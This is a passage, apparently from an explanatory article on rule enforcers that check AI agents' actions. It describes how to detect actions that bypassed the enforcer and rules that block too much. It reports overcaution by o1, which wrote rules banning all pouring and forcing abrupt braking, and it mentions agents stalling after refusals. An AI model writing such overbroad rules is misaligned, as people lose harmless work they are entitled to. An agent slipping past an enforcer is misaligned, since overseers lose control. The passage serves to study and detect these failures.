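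The builder can tell these two failures apart by comparing the enforcer's log with the records of the system that carries out the actions. If a forbidden payment appears in the bank's records but not in the log, it bypassed the enforcer. If the log lists it as permitted, a label or a rule was wrong.

The violation rate does not reveal excessive blocking, because it improves when more actions are blocked. One of the rules written by o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant. Another made a car brake abruptly for any obstacle within five metres. To detect such rules, the builder has to run harmless tasks with and without the enforcer and compare how many the agents finish. Many refusals of different harmless actions in the log suggest that a rule is too broad. An agent that repeats the same refused action, or stands still as Pac-Man did, may need retraining or a clearer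 explanation of what it is still allowed to do.
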